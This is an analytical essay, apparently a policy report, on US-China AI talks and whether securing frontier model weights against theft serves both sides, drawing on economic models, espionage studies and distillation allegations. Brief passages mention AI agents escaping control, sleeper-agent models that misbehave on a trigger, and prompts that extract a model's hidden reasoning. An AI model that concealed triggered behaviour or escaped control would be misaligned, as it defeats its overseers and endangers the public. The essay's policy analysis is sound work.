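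Later that month Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, for talks on trade and AI that Bessent called "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In these preparatory meetings Bessent focused on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

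The two leaders approved a continuing dialogue and the incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the White House's announcement that the dialogue would meet by November. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the White House text, adds that the channel should help calm serious incidents. The White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

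Bessent said future US-China discussions could cover protocols for responding to AI agents that escape control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said on 28 September that China was ready to continue the exchanges. He called the dialogue an "important pathway" toward AI that benefits everyone and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, but his reported answer didn't address Bessent's point about weapons.

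The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said that in the next stage he wanted the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command, and alert each other to serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had urged joint work to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

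It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date as 27 November and reported that both sides had confirmed it. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month.

### Misuse and incidents, but not weights

Neither Xinhua's report of the September agreement nor InfoCom's account of the White House text mentions the security of model weights. The aims that the newspapers attributed to Bessent in November don't include it either. His remark about weapons capabilities reaching non-state actors comes closest, since those capabilities can spread through theft, but the protocols he described were for responding to such a threat. The talks so far have been about misuse, incidents and human control.

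This weakens the diplomatic record as evidence that fear of terrorists is enough. China can agree to an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods without giving up any espionage. The right-hand side of the inequality is then close to zero, so even a mild fear of terrorists would justify agreeing. China's consent therefore shows that it will cooperate against shared dangers when it gives up little by doing so, and the Shanghai statement shows that it is willing to name terrorists as one of those dangers, but neither shows how much theft it would give up.

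The September texts might leave out weights for innocent reasons. They are short, and governments that haven't yet decided what counts as an incident are unlikely to have reached data-centre security. American negotiators may also see no reason to bargain over something American companies can do by themselves.

Still, the incident channel could help indirectly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. If the domestic rules covered theft, governments would learn about attempts that companies now mostly keep to themselves, which would give them better evidence about p. A warning that criminals had stolen weights in one country would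 also be useful to the other.

A company that reports a theft also reveals that its defences failed, and may reveal how. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An American developer would presumably be reluctant to let Washington pass details of a break-in to Beijing, whose spies might try the same route. An agreement could require each side to warn the other when weights are stolen, without explaining how the thieves got in. Such warnings would lose some of their technical value but keep most of their value for counterterrorism.

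### If one side is less afraid

Two states can fear the same thing to different degrees. Zheng describes the American and Chinese perceptions of the threat as "highly overlapping", yet lists "differing threat perceptions" among the reasons the Geneva talks produced nothing substantial. The two statements are compatible if the Geneva dispute was mainly about runaway AI and the overlap is mainly about terrorists. But each government can easily assume that the other sees the same dangers it does. Bessent's remark in June suggests that Washington, too, worries less about terrorists than about China.

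Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, adds a reason to expect trouble from the laggard in particular. He says that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on AI cooperation, and that the relationship may not support much more than September's modest results. By the inequality, a laggard close behind has less to steal, so it should give up less by agreeing to a deal. But it may also value each stolen month more if it thinks a few would put it ahead.

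The reply to this objection is that the two states don't have to fear terrorists equally. Each only has to expect hardening to leave it better off, and the leader needs very little fear for that because hardening also protects it from the laggard's spies. In the invented example, the leader saves $2 billion a year from theft alone, so unless its own security costs more than that, it should accept even if it isn't afraid of terrorists. The outcome therefore depends on the laggard's fear. The laggard could put the chance of an attack at 0.7 percent instead of 1 percent and still accept. At 0.1 percent, it would refuse, because it would expect hardening to prevent only $0.3 billion of harm, with $2 billion of theft at stake.

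Better information might narrow that difference. If Washington showed Beijing evidence of terrorists trying to obtain models, as Chan's proposal for sharing information would allow, China might raise its estimate. It might also suspect Washington of exaggerating, since the United States gains from hardening whether or not the threat is real. Evidence from China's own police and intelligence services would be more convincing.

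The leader could also pay the laggard to make up any shortfall. If the laggard is $1.7 billion short and the leader still puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent, the leader gains $5 billion from the deal before the cost of security ($3 billion in prevented harm and $2 billion in prevented theft) and can easily cover the difference. So if one side fears an attack less than the other, they have to bargain, but they can still reach a deal. Bessent and He Lifeng are also negotiating tariffs and investment alongside AI, which gives them other things to trade. In Geneva, however, China raised export controls. The United States already licenses some chip sales to China, such as Nvidia's H200, but after the Shenzhen summit Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips.

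## The case that the asymmetry is smaller than it looks

The laggard may lose less by signing than both positions so far assume, because the leader will harden its security whether or not the laggard signs. The laggard also has its own weights to lose, and the leader gives something up when its rival becomes more secure. The first point matters most because it means that signing may not be what causes the laggard to lose much of its access to the leader's weights.

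### If the leader hardens anyway

The inequality in the previous section compared mutual hardening with neither state hardening, but the leader can harden even if the laggard refuses to sign.

Suppose the laggard puts the yearly chance of an attack at 0.5 percent, instead of the 1 percent in the earlier example. Mutual hardening would spare it $1.5 billion a year in expected harm but cost it the $2 billion a year it gains from theft, so it would refuse. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the leader's hardening provides $1 billion of that protection, because its models are more dangerous if stolen, and the laggard's hardening provides the other $0.5 billion. The leader fears an attack as much as the laggard does. Security costs the leader $1 billion a year and the laggard, which has less to guard, $0.2 billion. The table shows yearly changes from no hardening, in billions of dollars.

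| Outcome | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither hardens | 0 | 0 |
| Only the leader hardens | 1.0 protection + 2.0 theft prevented − 1.0 cost = **+2.0** | 1.0 protection − 2.0 theft lost = **−1.0** |
| Both harden | 1.5 protection + 2.0 theft prevented − 1.0 cost = **+2.5** | 1.5 protection − 2.0 theft lost − 0.2 cost = **−0.7** |

The leader gains $2 billion by hardening alone, so it doesn't need the laggard's agreement. Once the leader has hardened, the laggard loses $1 billion if it does nothing and $0.7 billion if it hardens too, so it does better by hardening. This holds even for a laggard that minds falling behind. Its own hardening gains it $0.3 billion and widens the difference between the two states by only $0.2 billion, so by the earlier formula it would refuse to harden only if k were above 1.5. In the previous section, a k of 0.25 was enough for it to reject the deal.

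However, a laggard that gains by hardening can do so without an agreement. An agreement is useful if it makes the laggard take into account the $0.5 billion of protection that its security gives the leader. If security cost the laggard $0.7 billion, it would not harden for its own benefit, even though the two states together would gain $0.3 billion if it did. The leader could then pay it between $0.2 billion and $0.5 billion to harden. This is a much more modest bargain than one in which the laggard gives up theft.

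### What security costs the leader

Some American proposals for securing weights aren't conditional on any Chinese promise. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made 23 recommendations for managing AI systems that do AI research. One is for American agencies to write guidelines for protecting weights at SL4 or SL5 and try them out in a government facility. IFP presents this as consistent with the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025. It argues that secure weights would stop China from quickly erasing the American lead. It expects theft to become more tempting, because a rival that stole a model able to do AI research by itself could use it to train its own models.

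A Chinese official who read this would have reason to think that refusing an agreement wouldn't keep weight theft possible for long. The official would also see that Americans want security partly to stay ahead, which is what the laggard objected to.

The leader may do less than its experts recommend. IFP says AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced, state-backed thieves from stealing their weights. The direct cost of security is probably manageable. IFP cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small demonstration of a secure data centre that runs models, and $277 million to $345 million for an enterprise-scale version.

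The slowdown in research could matter more. IFP wants companies to monitor their software more closely, keep staff under physical surveillance and silo information so that groups of researchers can't see each other's work, which would presumably slow their progress. By Gan's equations, if theft supplied a tenth of diffusion and hardening stopped all theft, the leader's research could slow by about 8 percent before its lead began to shrink. Nobody has measured whether SL4 would slow research by more or less than that.

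The companies that pay for security also do not receive all of its benefits. In the table, hardening is worth $3 billion a year to the leader before costs, but much of that goes to the public, which is safer, and to the government, which keeps its strategic advantage. If the companies that hold the weights received only a quarter of the benefit, or $0.75 billion, they would not spend $1 billion to get it. If only one company slowed its research, it might also lose ground to American competitors. IFP recognises the general problem and hopes that technology for checking how companies use their computers will help them coordinate on security measures that are "individually too costly but collectively worthwhile".

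Congress could deal with most of this by requiring all American developers to secure their model weights. Washington would need China's agreement only if it held back from imposing that requirement for fear that it would slow American research and let China catch up. That fear is plausible, but acting on it would be odd because leaving the weights exposed also helps China catch up.

Past leaders have left valuable secrets exposed despite strong reasons to protect them. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, several agencies handled counterintelligence for the American atomic bomb project, which couldn't be choosy about whom it hired in the middle of the Second World War. The project's leaders also cared more about avoiding political oversight than about preventing espionage. Two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium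 bomb.

So if the laggard refuses, the leader will probably harden only partway. Let q be the share of full hardening that the leader would do alone. In the example, the leader's full hardening costs the laggard a net $1 billion a year ($2 billion in lost theft, less $1 billion in protection). An agreement that completes the job adds the missing share, 1 − q, and the laggard gains $0.3 billion from its own hardening. It signs if

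0.3 > 1 − q

which means that it must expect the leader to do more than 70 percent of the job anyway. The more an agreement changes what the leader does, the less the laggard wants it. The argument that the leader will harden alone therefore works best for agreements that would add only a little to the leader's security. It does much less for one that is supposed to take American developers from SL3 to SL5.

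### The laggard's own weights

The table omits whatever the laggard itself would lose to theft. American spies are one obvious threat. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies direct more of their collection at Chinese AI executives, lead researchers, laboratories' computer systems and the IT companies that serve them. The stated purpose is warning of dangerous developments, but an agency with access to a laboratory's systems could presumably copy weights too.

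Third states may also want the laggard's weights. *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, published on The Strategist, an Australian think tank's commentary site, counts around 40 reported state-sponsored cyberespionage operations between 2014 and 2016 and hundreds since. Most victims are in advanced economies, but the attackers increasingly target private companies and other organisations in Asia and the Middle East.

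Securing model weights also helps protect them from tampering, and this benefit doesn't depend on who is ahead. IFP supports a proposal for an American office that would test the country's AI systems for sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. Chinese developers have the same reason to worry. A laggard's model may not be worth stealing, but if the country's banks and factories depend on it, an enemy could do a lot of damage by altering it.

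Suppose hardening its weights saves the laggard $0.5 billion a year that the leader's spies would otherwise take. When both states harden, the laggard's loss falls from $0.7 billion to $0.2 billion and the leader's gain falls from $2.5 billion to $2 billion. The laggard would now sign an agreement if it expected the leader to do just 20 percent of the hardening without one. Its own hardening would also narrow the gap between the two states from $3 billion to $2.2 billion, so a laggard concerned about relative gains would now have a reason to harden. These savings apply only to weights that the laggard keeps closed.

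There is some statistical evidence that technological peers spy on each other. Akoto (2024), in *Who spies on whom?*, tested the common view that such spying should be heaviest between countries that make different things. He compared pairs of countries in a global sample on the complexity of their products (roughly, the know-how needed to make them) and on state-sponsored cyber economic espionage between them. As the complexity of two countries' products diverged, they became significantly less likely to target each other. Akoto's explanation is that stolen information is worth most to a country whose industries are already similar enough to use it.

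This suggests that a laggard with a serious AI industry should expect to be a target as well as a thief, so mutual hardening would give it some useful protection too. But two similar countries don't necessarily steal equally valuable things from each other. The main example in Akoto's *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage*, an article for general readers, is a 2012 attack on SolarWorld, an American solar panel manufacturer. Chinese companies used the stolen designs to develop competing products. Both countries had solar industries, but in this case the secrets went from the leader to the laggard.

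Akoto's explanation also counts against the view that a laggard close behind has little to lose. A country with good engineers and plenty of chips can do more with a stolen model than one without them. As the gap closes, there is less to steal, but the laggard makes better use of what it steals, so theft could stay valuable until the two are nearly level.

Yoo and Lee (2026), in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, give a reason to expect the spying to be lopsided. They examined 747,716 cases from 2001 to 2020, each covering one country's behaviour toward another in a single year, and found that countries under export sanctions were more likely to conduct cyberespionage against the countries that imposed them. Because sanctions can be a punishment for spying, they used a two-stage statistical method meant to separate cause from effect. China faces American restrictions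 on advanced chips and the United States faces nothing comparable from China in AI, so China probably has the stronger motive to steal. But such data can include only attacks that somebody detected and attributed, so they may miss much of the leader's spying.

An older economic model makes the asymmetry look smaller, but it may also count against hardening. In *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage* (Whitney and Gaisford, 1999), a country that spies cuts its companies' costs and can improve their position against foreign competitors. It typically gains even when the target runs counter-espionage operations. When two producing countries spy on each other, both can end up better off because technology moves in both directions. Consumers generally benefit too.

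Even the leader could lose if both sides secured their weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose the leader's secrets are worth $3 billion to the laggard, the laggard's are worth $1 billion to the leader, and each theft costs the victim 30 percent of what the thief gains. The laggard gains $3 billion and loses $0.3 billion. The leader gains $1 billion and loses $0.9 billion, so it comes out $0.1 billion ahead even though the laggard steals much more from it than it steals in return. Perfect security on both sides would then leave both states worse off, not counting any protection against terrorists.

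If Whitney and Gaisford are right about AI, the leader also loses when spying stops, but one of its main reasons for securing its weights disappears. Their result probably applies better to ordinary commercial technology than to frontier models. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion*, a working paper, describes a leader and a laggard that divide their resources between consumption and arms when neither is sure of keeping what it produces. In that setting, the leader might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology. AI seems to be such a technology, particularly when the same model can write office software and attack computer networks. A leader in that position would see a stolen model as a military problem, even if the theft also made goods cheaper.

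### A rival that is harder to watch

If both sides tightened security, the leader would know less about what the laggard is doing. IFP wants American intelligence to warn of Chinese AI work that poses imminent risks, and to find out where China is evading export controls or breaking commitments to manage risk. Some of that information would have to come from inside Chinese laboratories' systems, and security measures that keep out criminals would also make those systems harder for American intelligence to enter.

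A commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* asked how a state could know it was leading if secrecy were good and spying ineffective. Such a state would have to assume that its rival was at least level, and would then put as little as it could into safety. Another commenter replied that a project can keep its techniques secret while its achievements are known. The wartime bomb project concealed both, but AI rivals could know roughly how capable each other's systems were without knowing how they worked. The first commenter then asked how anyone would get states to disclose those achievements honestly and credibly.

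Anyone can test a published model to see what it can do. IFP also lists ways of estimating a rival's computing power that good laboratory security wouldn't block, including satellite imagery, infrared sensing and tracking the supply of chips. The serious loss would be knowledge of models that a developer has built but not released. A spy who steals such a model can run it to see what it does, which satellites can't show. In theory, the leader's spies would keep much of this access under SL3 but very little under SL5.

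In the last version of the example, the laggard's hardening gave the leader $0.5 billion of protection from terrorists and cost it $0.5 billion in weights it could no longer steal, so the leader broke even. If the leader also lost intelligence, it would prefer a rival with poor security. The United States might then harden its own weights and say nothing about China's. The leader would be the one reluctant to see both sides secure their weights, unless it seriously feared that terrorists would steal a Chinese model.

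### Whether falling behind makes a laggard reckless

The leader would also lose if a laggard that could no longer steal weights cut corners on safety to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han tested something close to this with people playing an online game (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026).

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and always earned them more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose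 with the share of rounds played Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions made by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Their main predictions, registered in advance, failed. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those who faced 60 percent, and people's taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict how they played. The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis they ran afterwards.

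In that analysis, the effect of falling behind depends on what the two players did in the previous round. The table is calculated from the coefficients in the researchers' fullest model.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step behind |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | +34% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | −16% |
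| Both players chose Unsafe | −19% |

A 34 percent rise in the odds would take a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 percent to about 57 percent. The 34 percent figure is the only one of the four that the researchers tested directly, and it is barely significant (p = 0.048). When they left out how each participant had played in the first round, it was no longer significant (p = 0.113). The effect reverses after a player's own Unsafe choice, when those behind are less likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler model that ignored the previous round's combination of choices, race position had no significant effect at the usual threshold. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

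The result for the rival's behaviour is stronger. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even this is only an association, because each choice depends on everything both players did before it.

The game differs greatly from a contest between states. Participants were individuals who could earn a bonus of at most £5 in about twenty minutes, whereas governments have advisers, domestic rivals and years in which to change course. Risk-taking in the game threatened only the winner's own earnings, but a reckless AI developer could harm people in both countries. That might make a government more careful, or less careful if others would bear most of the harm. The game also did not include theft, so the researchers couldn't compare laggards that could copy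 the leader with those that couldn't. At most, the experiment makes it slightly more plausible that a state takes more risks when it falls behind. It provides no estimate of how much hardening would contribute to that effect.

Akoto expects cutting China off from American technology to push its intelligence agencies to try harder to get it. The precedents he cites offer some support. South Africa covertly obtained nuclear weapons technology while under sanctions in the 1980s, and Israel secretly sought military technology when it faced arms embargoes in the 1960s. In both cases, other countries had refused to sell. Securing model weights doesn't withhold anything that was ever for sale, and Akoto himself recommends stronger cyber defences, so his argument applies more to export controls than to the security of weights.

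If states copy each other's recklessness, as the participants seem to have done, a leader's conduct could matter more than the length of its lead. IFP hopes that a longer lead would let American companies shift computing power from automating research to safety work. That shift could encourage caution in China, but only if Chinese officials could see it, and tighter security at American laboratories would make it harder to see.

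## How much theft is worth to a laggard that can also copy by other means

The argument that hardening drives the laggard away works only if stolen weights are valuable. If they add little to what a laggard can learn in other ways, the asymmetry is small, and even a mild fear of terrorists could outweigh it. In the inequality from the case for a shared fear of terrorists, E is the yearly value of stolen weights to the laggard. It depends on what a stolen copy can do, how long it stays useful, and what the laggard could copy without stealing.

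### What a thief gets

The simplest use of stolen weights is to run the model. Once engineers have it working on their own machines, an intelligence service could use it to write software or look for flaws in a rival's networks. The thief can also train the model further for a particular military or industrial task, which costs far less than building a model from scratch.

A less obvious use of a stolen model is to train the laggard's own models on its answers. A company that distills a rival's model through its public service has to pay for each answer, hide its identity and see only what the developer chooses to show. A thief who holds the weights can generate as many answers as its chips allow. It can also see the step-by-step reasoning that developers often hide from customers, and the probability the model gave to every possible next word. The laggard could therefore improve its own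 models without openly using the stolen one. It would have good reason to avoid open use, since a Chinese company that published stolen weights under its own name would risk the American developer recognising them.

However, stolen weights don't come with the chips needed to run them. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article from Just Security, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. If each country devoted the same fraction of its chips to the same model, the United States could run about five copies for every Chinese one. That gap would matter little to an intelligence service that needs a few hundred copies, but it would matter a lot to a government that wanted the model in every factory and ministry.

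A laggard that steals the weights also doesn't learn how to build the next model, because the training data, the records of failed experiments and the researchers who know what to try next all stay with the developer. If it steals a model in January, that model will be months old by the summer, and its own researchers will be little better at building a replacement.

### How long a stolen model stays useful

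Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If Chinese spies copied the best American model on the day it came out and China could run it immediately, China would have a model seven months ahead of its own. Three months later, the stolen model would be only four months ahead of what Chinese developers had built. After seven months they would have built one just as good, and the stolen copy would add nothing. American developers would have advanced too, so China would again be seven months behind.

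To stay level with the leader, the laggard would have to steal each new model as it appeared. Lasting access to a developer's network is therefore worth much more than any one stolen model, though it is harder to keep.

The value of a single theft grows roughly with the square of the lag, because a longer lag means the stolen model is both further ahead and useful for longer. The advantage, added up month by month, is 7 × 7 / 2 = 24.5 for a seven-month lag and about 6.1 for a lag of three and a half months, so halving the lag cuts the value of a theft to a quarter.

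That calculation only accounts for the model going out of date, but some uses don't take long. A state looking for weaknesses in its rival's power grid might need the model for only a few weeks.

If models can do AI research, the benefit of stealing one could also outlast its usefulness. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a postulated "intelligence explosion", in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new American model speeds up research by 50%, and that China would otherwise wait seven months for one like it. By stealing the model, China makes 10.5 months of progress in those seven months, and it keeps the extra 3.5 months of progress after the stolen copy is obsolete. It could use that extra progress to build a model that speeds up research further.

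The real gain may be smaller. Automated researchers need chips to run and to test their ideas, and China has far fewer than the United States. The American developer would also have been using the same model from the start, so China might gain those months and still not close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves doubt that winning a race to very powerful AI would let a state dominate the loser completely. If they're right, gaining a few months through theft is less likely to be decisive.

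### What theft has been worth in the past

The best measurement of what a thief gains comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied how information supplied by East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 affected the gap in total factor productivity between the two Germanys. Total factor productivity is the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

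They found that the information narrowed the gap significantly. They estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. A ratio of 50 percent, for example, would have been about 43 percent. Spread evenly over two decades, the gain from espionage is about 0.7 percent a year.

The published estimate alone makes the size of the effect look more certain than it is. An earlier version by Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the average gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, while BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of their working paper, says the gap would have been 9.5 percent larger. Both figures describe the gap, while the published one describes the ratio, so they can't be compared with it directly. The summary also reports similar results with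 output per worker instead of total factor productivity.

Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, and it was largest in sectors close to the West German frontier. Both findings suggest that stolen weights could be worth a lot to China, because the weights of a leading model are about as valuable as a single stolen item can be, and Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier to use them.

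But an East German factory that learned a new process could use it for years, whereas a stolen model goes out of date in months. East Germany also had fewer other ways to learn, because Western export controls and a closed border kept out much of what its engineers wanted. A Chinese developer can read American research as it appears and query American models through intermediaries. The study is good evidence that a capable laggard can gain from theft, but the 13.3 percent measures the effect of twenty years of spying across an industrial economy, so it is little help in estimating the value of one model.

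In their March 2026 draft, *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli measured what theft does to its victims. They collected 164 publicly disclosed attempts to steal secrets from American firms, 126 of which succeeded. They attribute 129 of the attempts to China. They compared the targeted firms with others in the same industry, before and after the spying began.

Within five years, firms that lost secrets had about 40 percent less revenue and R&D spending than the comparison implies they would have had without the theft. Firms that stopped the thieves had no such decline, which suggests that the theft caused it. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that firms with weak security might also be badly run in other ways and have declined anyway, but they found no significant differences between the two groups before the spying. The difference in outcomes between successful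 and failed thefts is statistically clear for revenue but not for R&D.

They could identify a publicly traded suspect company in only 27 cases, so they couldn't measure the thieves' profits in the same way and looked at trade instead. American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 40 percent over ten years and world exports by 10 percent, while Chinese exports showed no gain to offset the American loss. This evidence is weaker, because Chinese exports rose even in sectors where the spying had failed, which makes it hard to know how they would have changed without it. Chinese firms may also have used stolen technology to replace imports at home, a benefit that wouldn't show up in export figures.

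If theft costs the victim more than it gives the thief, the laggard is more likely to refuse a bargain over hardening, but the leader can pay it more to agree. In the earlier example of relative gains, the leader saved exactly what the laggard gave up. The laggard avoided $3 billion of harm by giving up $2 billion of theft, and refused once k, the weight it puts on the difference between the two sides' gains, reached 0.25. If the leader instead saves three times what the laggard gives up, it pulls further ahead, and the laggard refuses once k reaches 0.125. The leader's gain before security costs also rises, from $5 billion to $9 billion, and it can use some of the increase to pay the laggard.

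Two of Kao and Tadepalli's findings have opposite implications for the theft of weights. Revenue losses were concentrated in cases where the victims claimed high damages in court, as a frontier developer that lost its best model surely would. But losses were also largest in industries that spend relatively little on R&D. Kao and Tadepalli tentatively favor the explanation that technology in faster-moving industries soon becomes obsolete whether or not anyone steals it. AI moves very fast, so if they are right, a stolen model should do less lasting harm to the leader and bring less lasting benefit to the laggard.

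The cases also vary widely, and some have little bearing on the value of a trained model. In one, a manager at an American irrigation company's Chinese plant passed the company's pricing strategy to a local competitor, which then undercut it. The data can also include only thefts that somebody detected and disclosed, which may differ greatly from those that nobody noticed.

### Theft in games and scenarios

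People who design exercises about AI races usually expect theft to matter. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, and lists the theft of model weights or secret methods among the most common events. Late in a game, one side often led in cyber power and the other in AI research, and a theft on the final turn could immediately change the race. Such a theft often made the situation less stable.

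None of this is evidence of what stolen weights are worth, because the designers wrote cyber power into the rules and a dice roll can decide whether an attack works. The findings are also the three lead facilitators' reflections, drawn from memory with the help of written reports on only 17 of the games.

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, China steals the weights of a leading American model and uses them to speed up its own research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the scenario's writers predict a race between the two countries without endorsing one. The scenario illustrates how automated research could make theft more valuable, but its writers chose both the theft and its consequences.

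### What distillation can replace

Distillation is the closest substitute for stolen weights for a laggard that wants a better model soon. A developer sends a stronger "teacher" model many questions and tasks, saves its answers and trains a "student" model on them. The student picks up skills that show in the answers, such as writing code, reasoning in steps or using software tools. It doesn't get the teacher's weights, and it may not learn what the questions and tasks didn't cover.

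In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings distinguishes two stages of building a model. Pretraining gives the model its basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power. Post-training improves its performance on specific tasks, and this is where data from other models is most immediately useful. A developer that distills therefore still needs a capable model of its own to start from, whereas stolen weights contain the results of both stages.

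Distillation is widespread in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, and found that the practice had spread from academic research into industry. Specialist workers now prepare the training material, and companies have written software to automate the process. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. According to Reuters, distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller models that cost less to run, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips.

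A laggard can start distilling a new model soon after its release. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax reportedly switched its distillation to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Theft would be much slower if breaking into Anthropic's servers took months. But distillation works only on models that developers let customers use, so theft has a clear advantage for models they hold back.

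The table compares theft with the main ways a laggard could do without it.

| Route | What the laggard gets | What it still lacks | Does hardening weights close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A complete model, including unreleased ones | Chips, staff knowledge, most of the method for the next model | Partly or largely, depending on the security level |
| Distillation | Selected skills of models on sale | The teacher's broad abilities, and any model its developer holds back | No |
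| Open-weight models | A complete model, legally | The best models, if their developers keep them closed | No |
| Stolen training methods | Better models from then on | A finished model now | Partly, where the same guards and networks protect both |
| Published research and hiring | Ideas and know-how | A finished model now | No |

A laggard can hire on a large scale. Kao and Tadepalli report that by 2018 more than 7,000 people had joined China's Thousand Talents Program, which recruits scientists and entrepreneurs from abroad. Most such collaboration is legitimate, though several of their theft cases involve the programme. Chinese developers can also obtain chips and train models themselves. According to Just Security, a senior American official said in February that the US government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

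### What the American agencies allege

How well distillation can substitute for stealing weights depends partly on how much Chinese developers already rely on it, and the American and Chinese governments give opposite accounts of this. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematically extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024.

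The most important allegation for the value of theft is that the companies depend on distillation. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models. They also argue that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it got through distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the allegations company by company.

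The agencies say the companies disguised their requests with fraudulent accounts, cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries known as transfer stations, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. The agencies also describe prompts that get a model to reconstruct, after answering, how it might have reached its answer, which can expose reasoning its developer meant to hide. They write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

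AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China rejected the accusations the next day. The Commerce Ministry called them groundless, said that AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to AP. Moonshot had previously told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not distillation.

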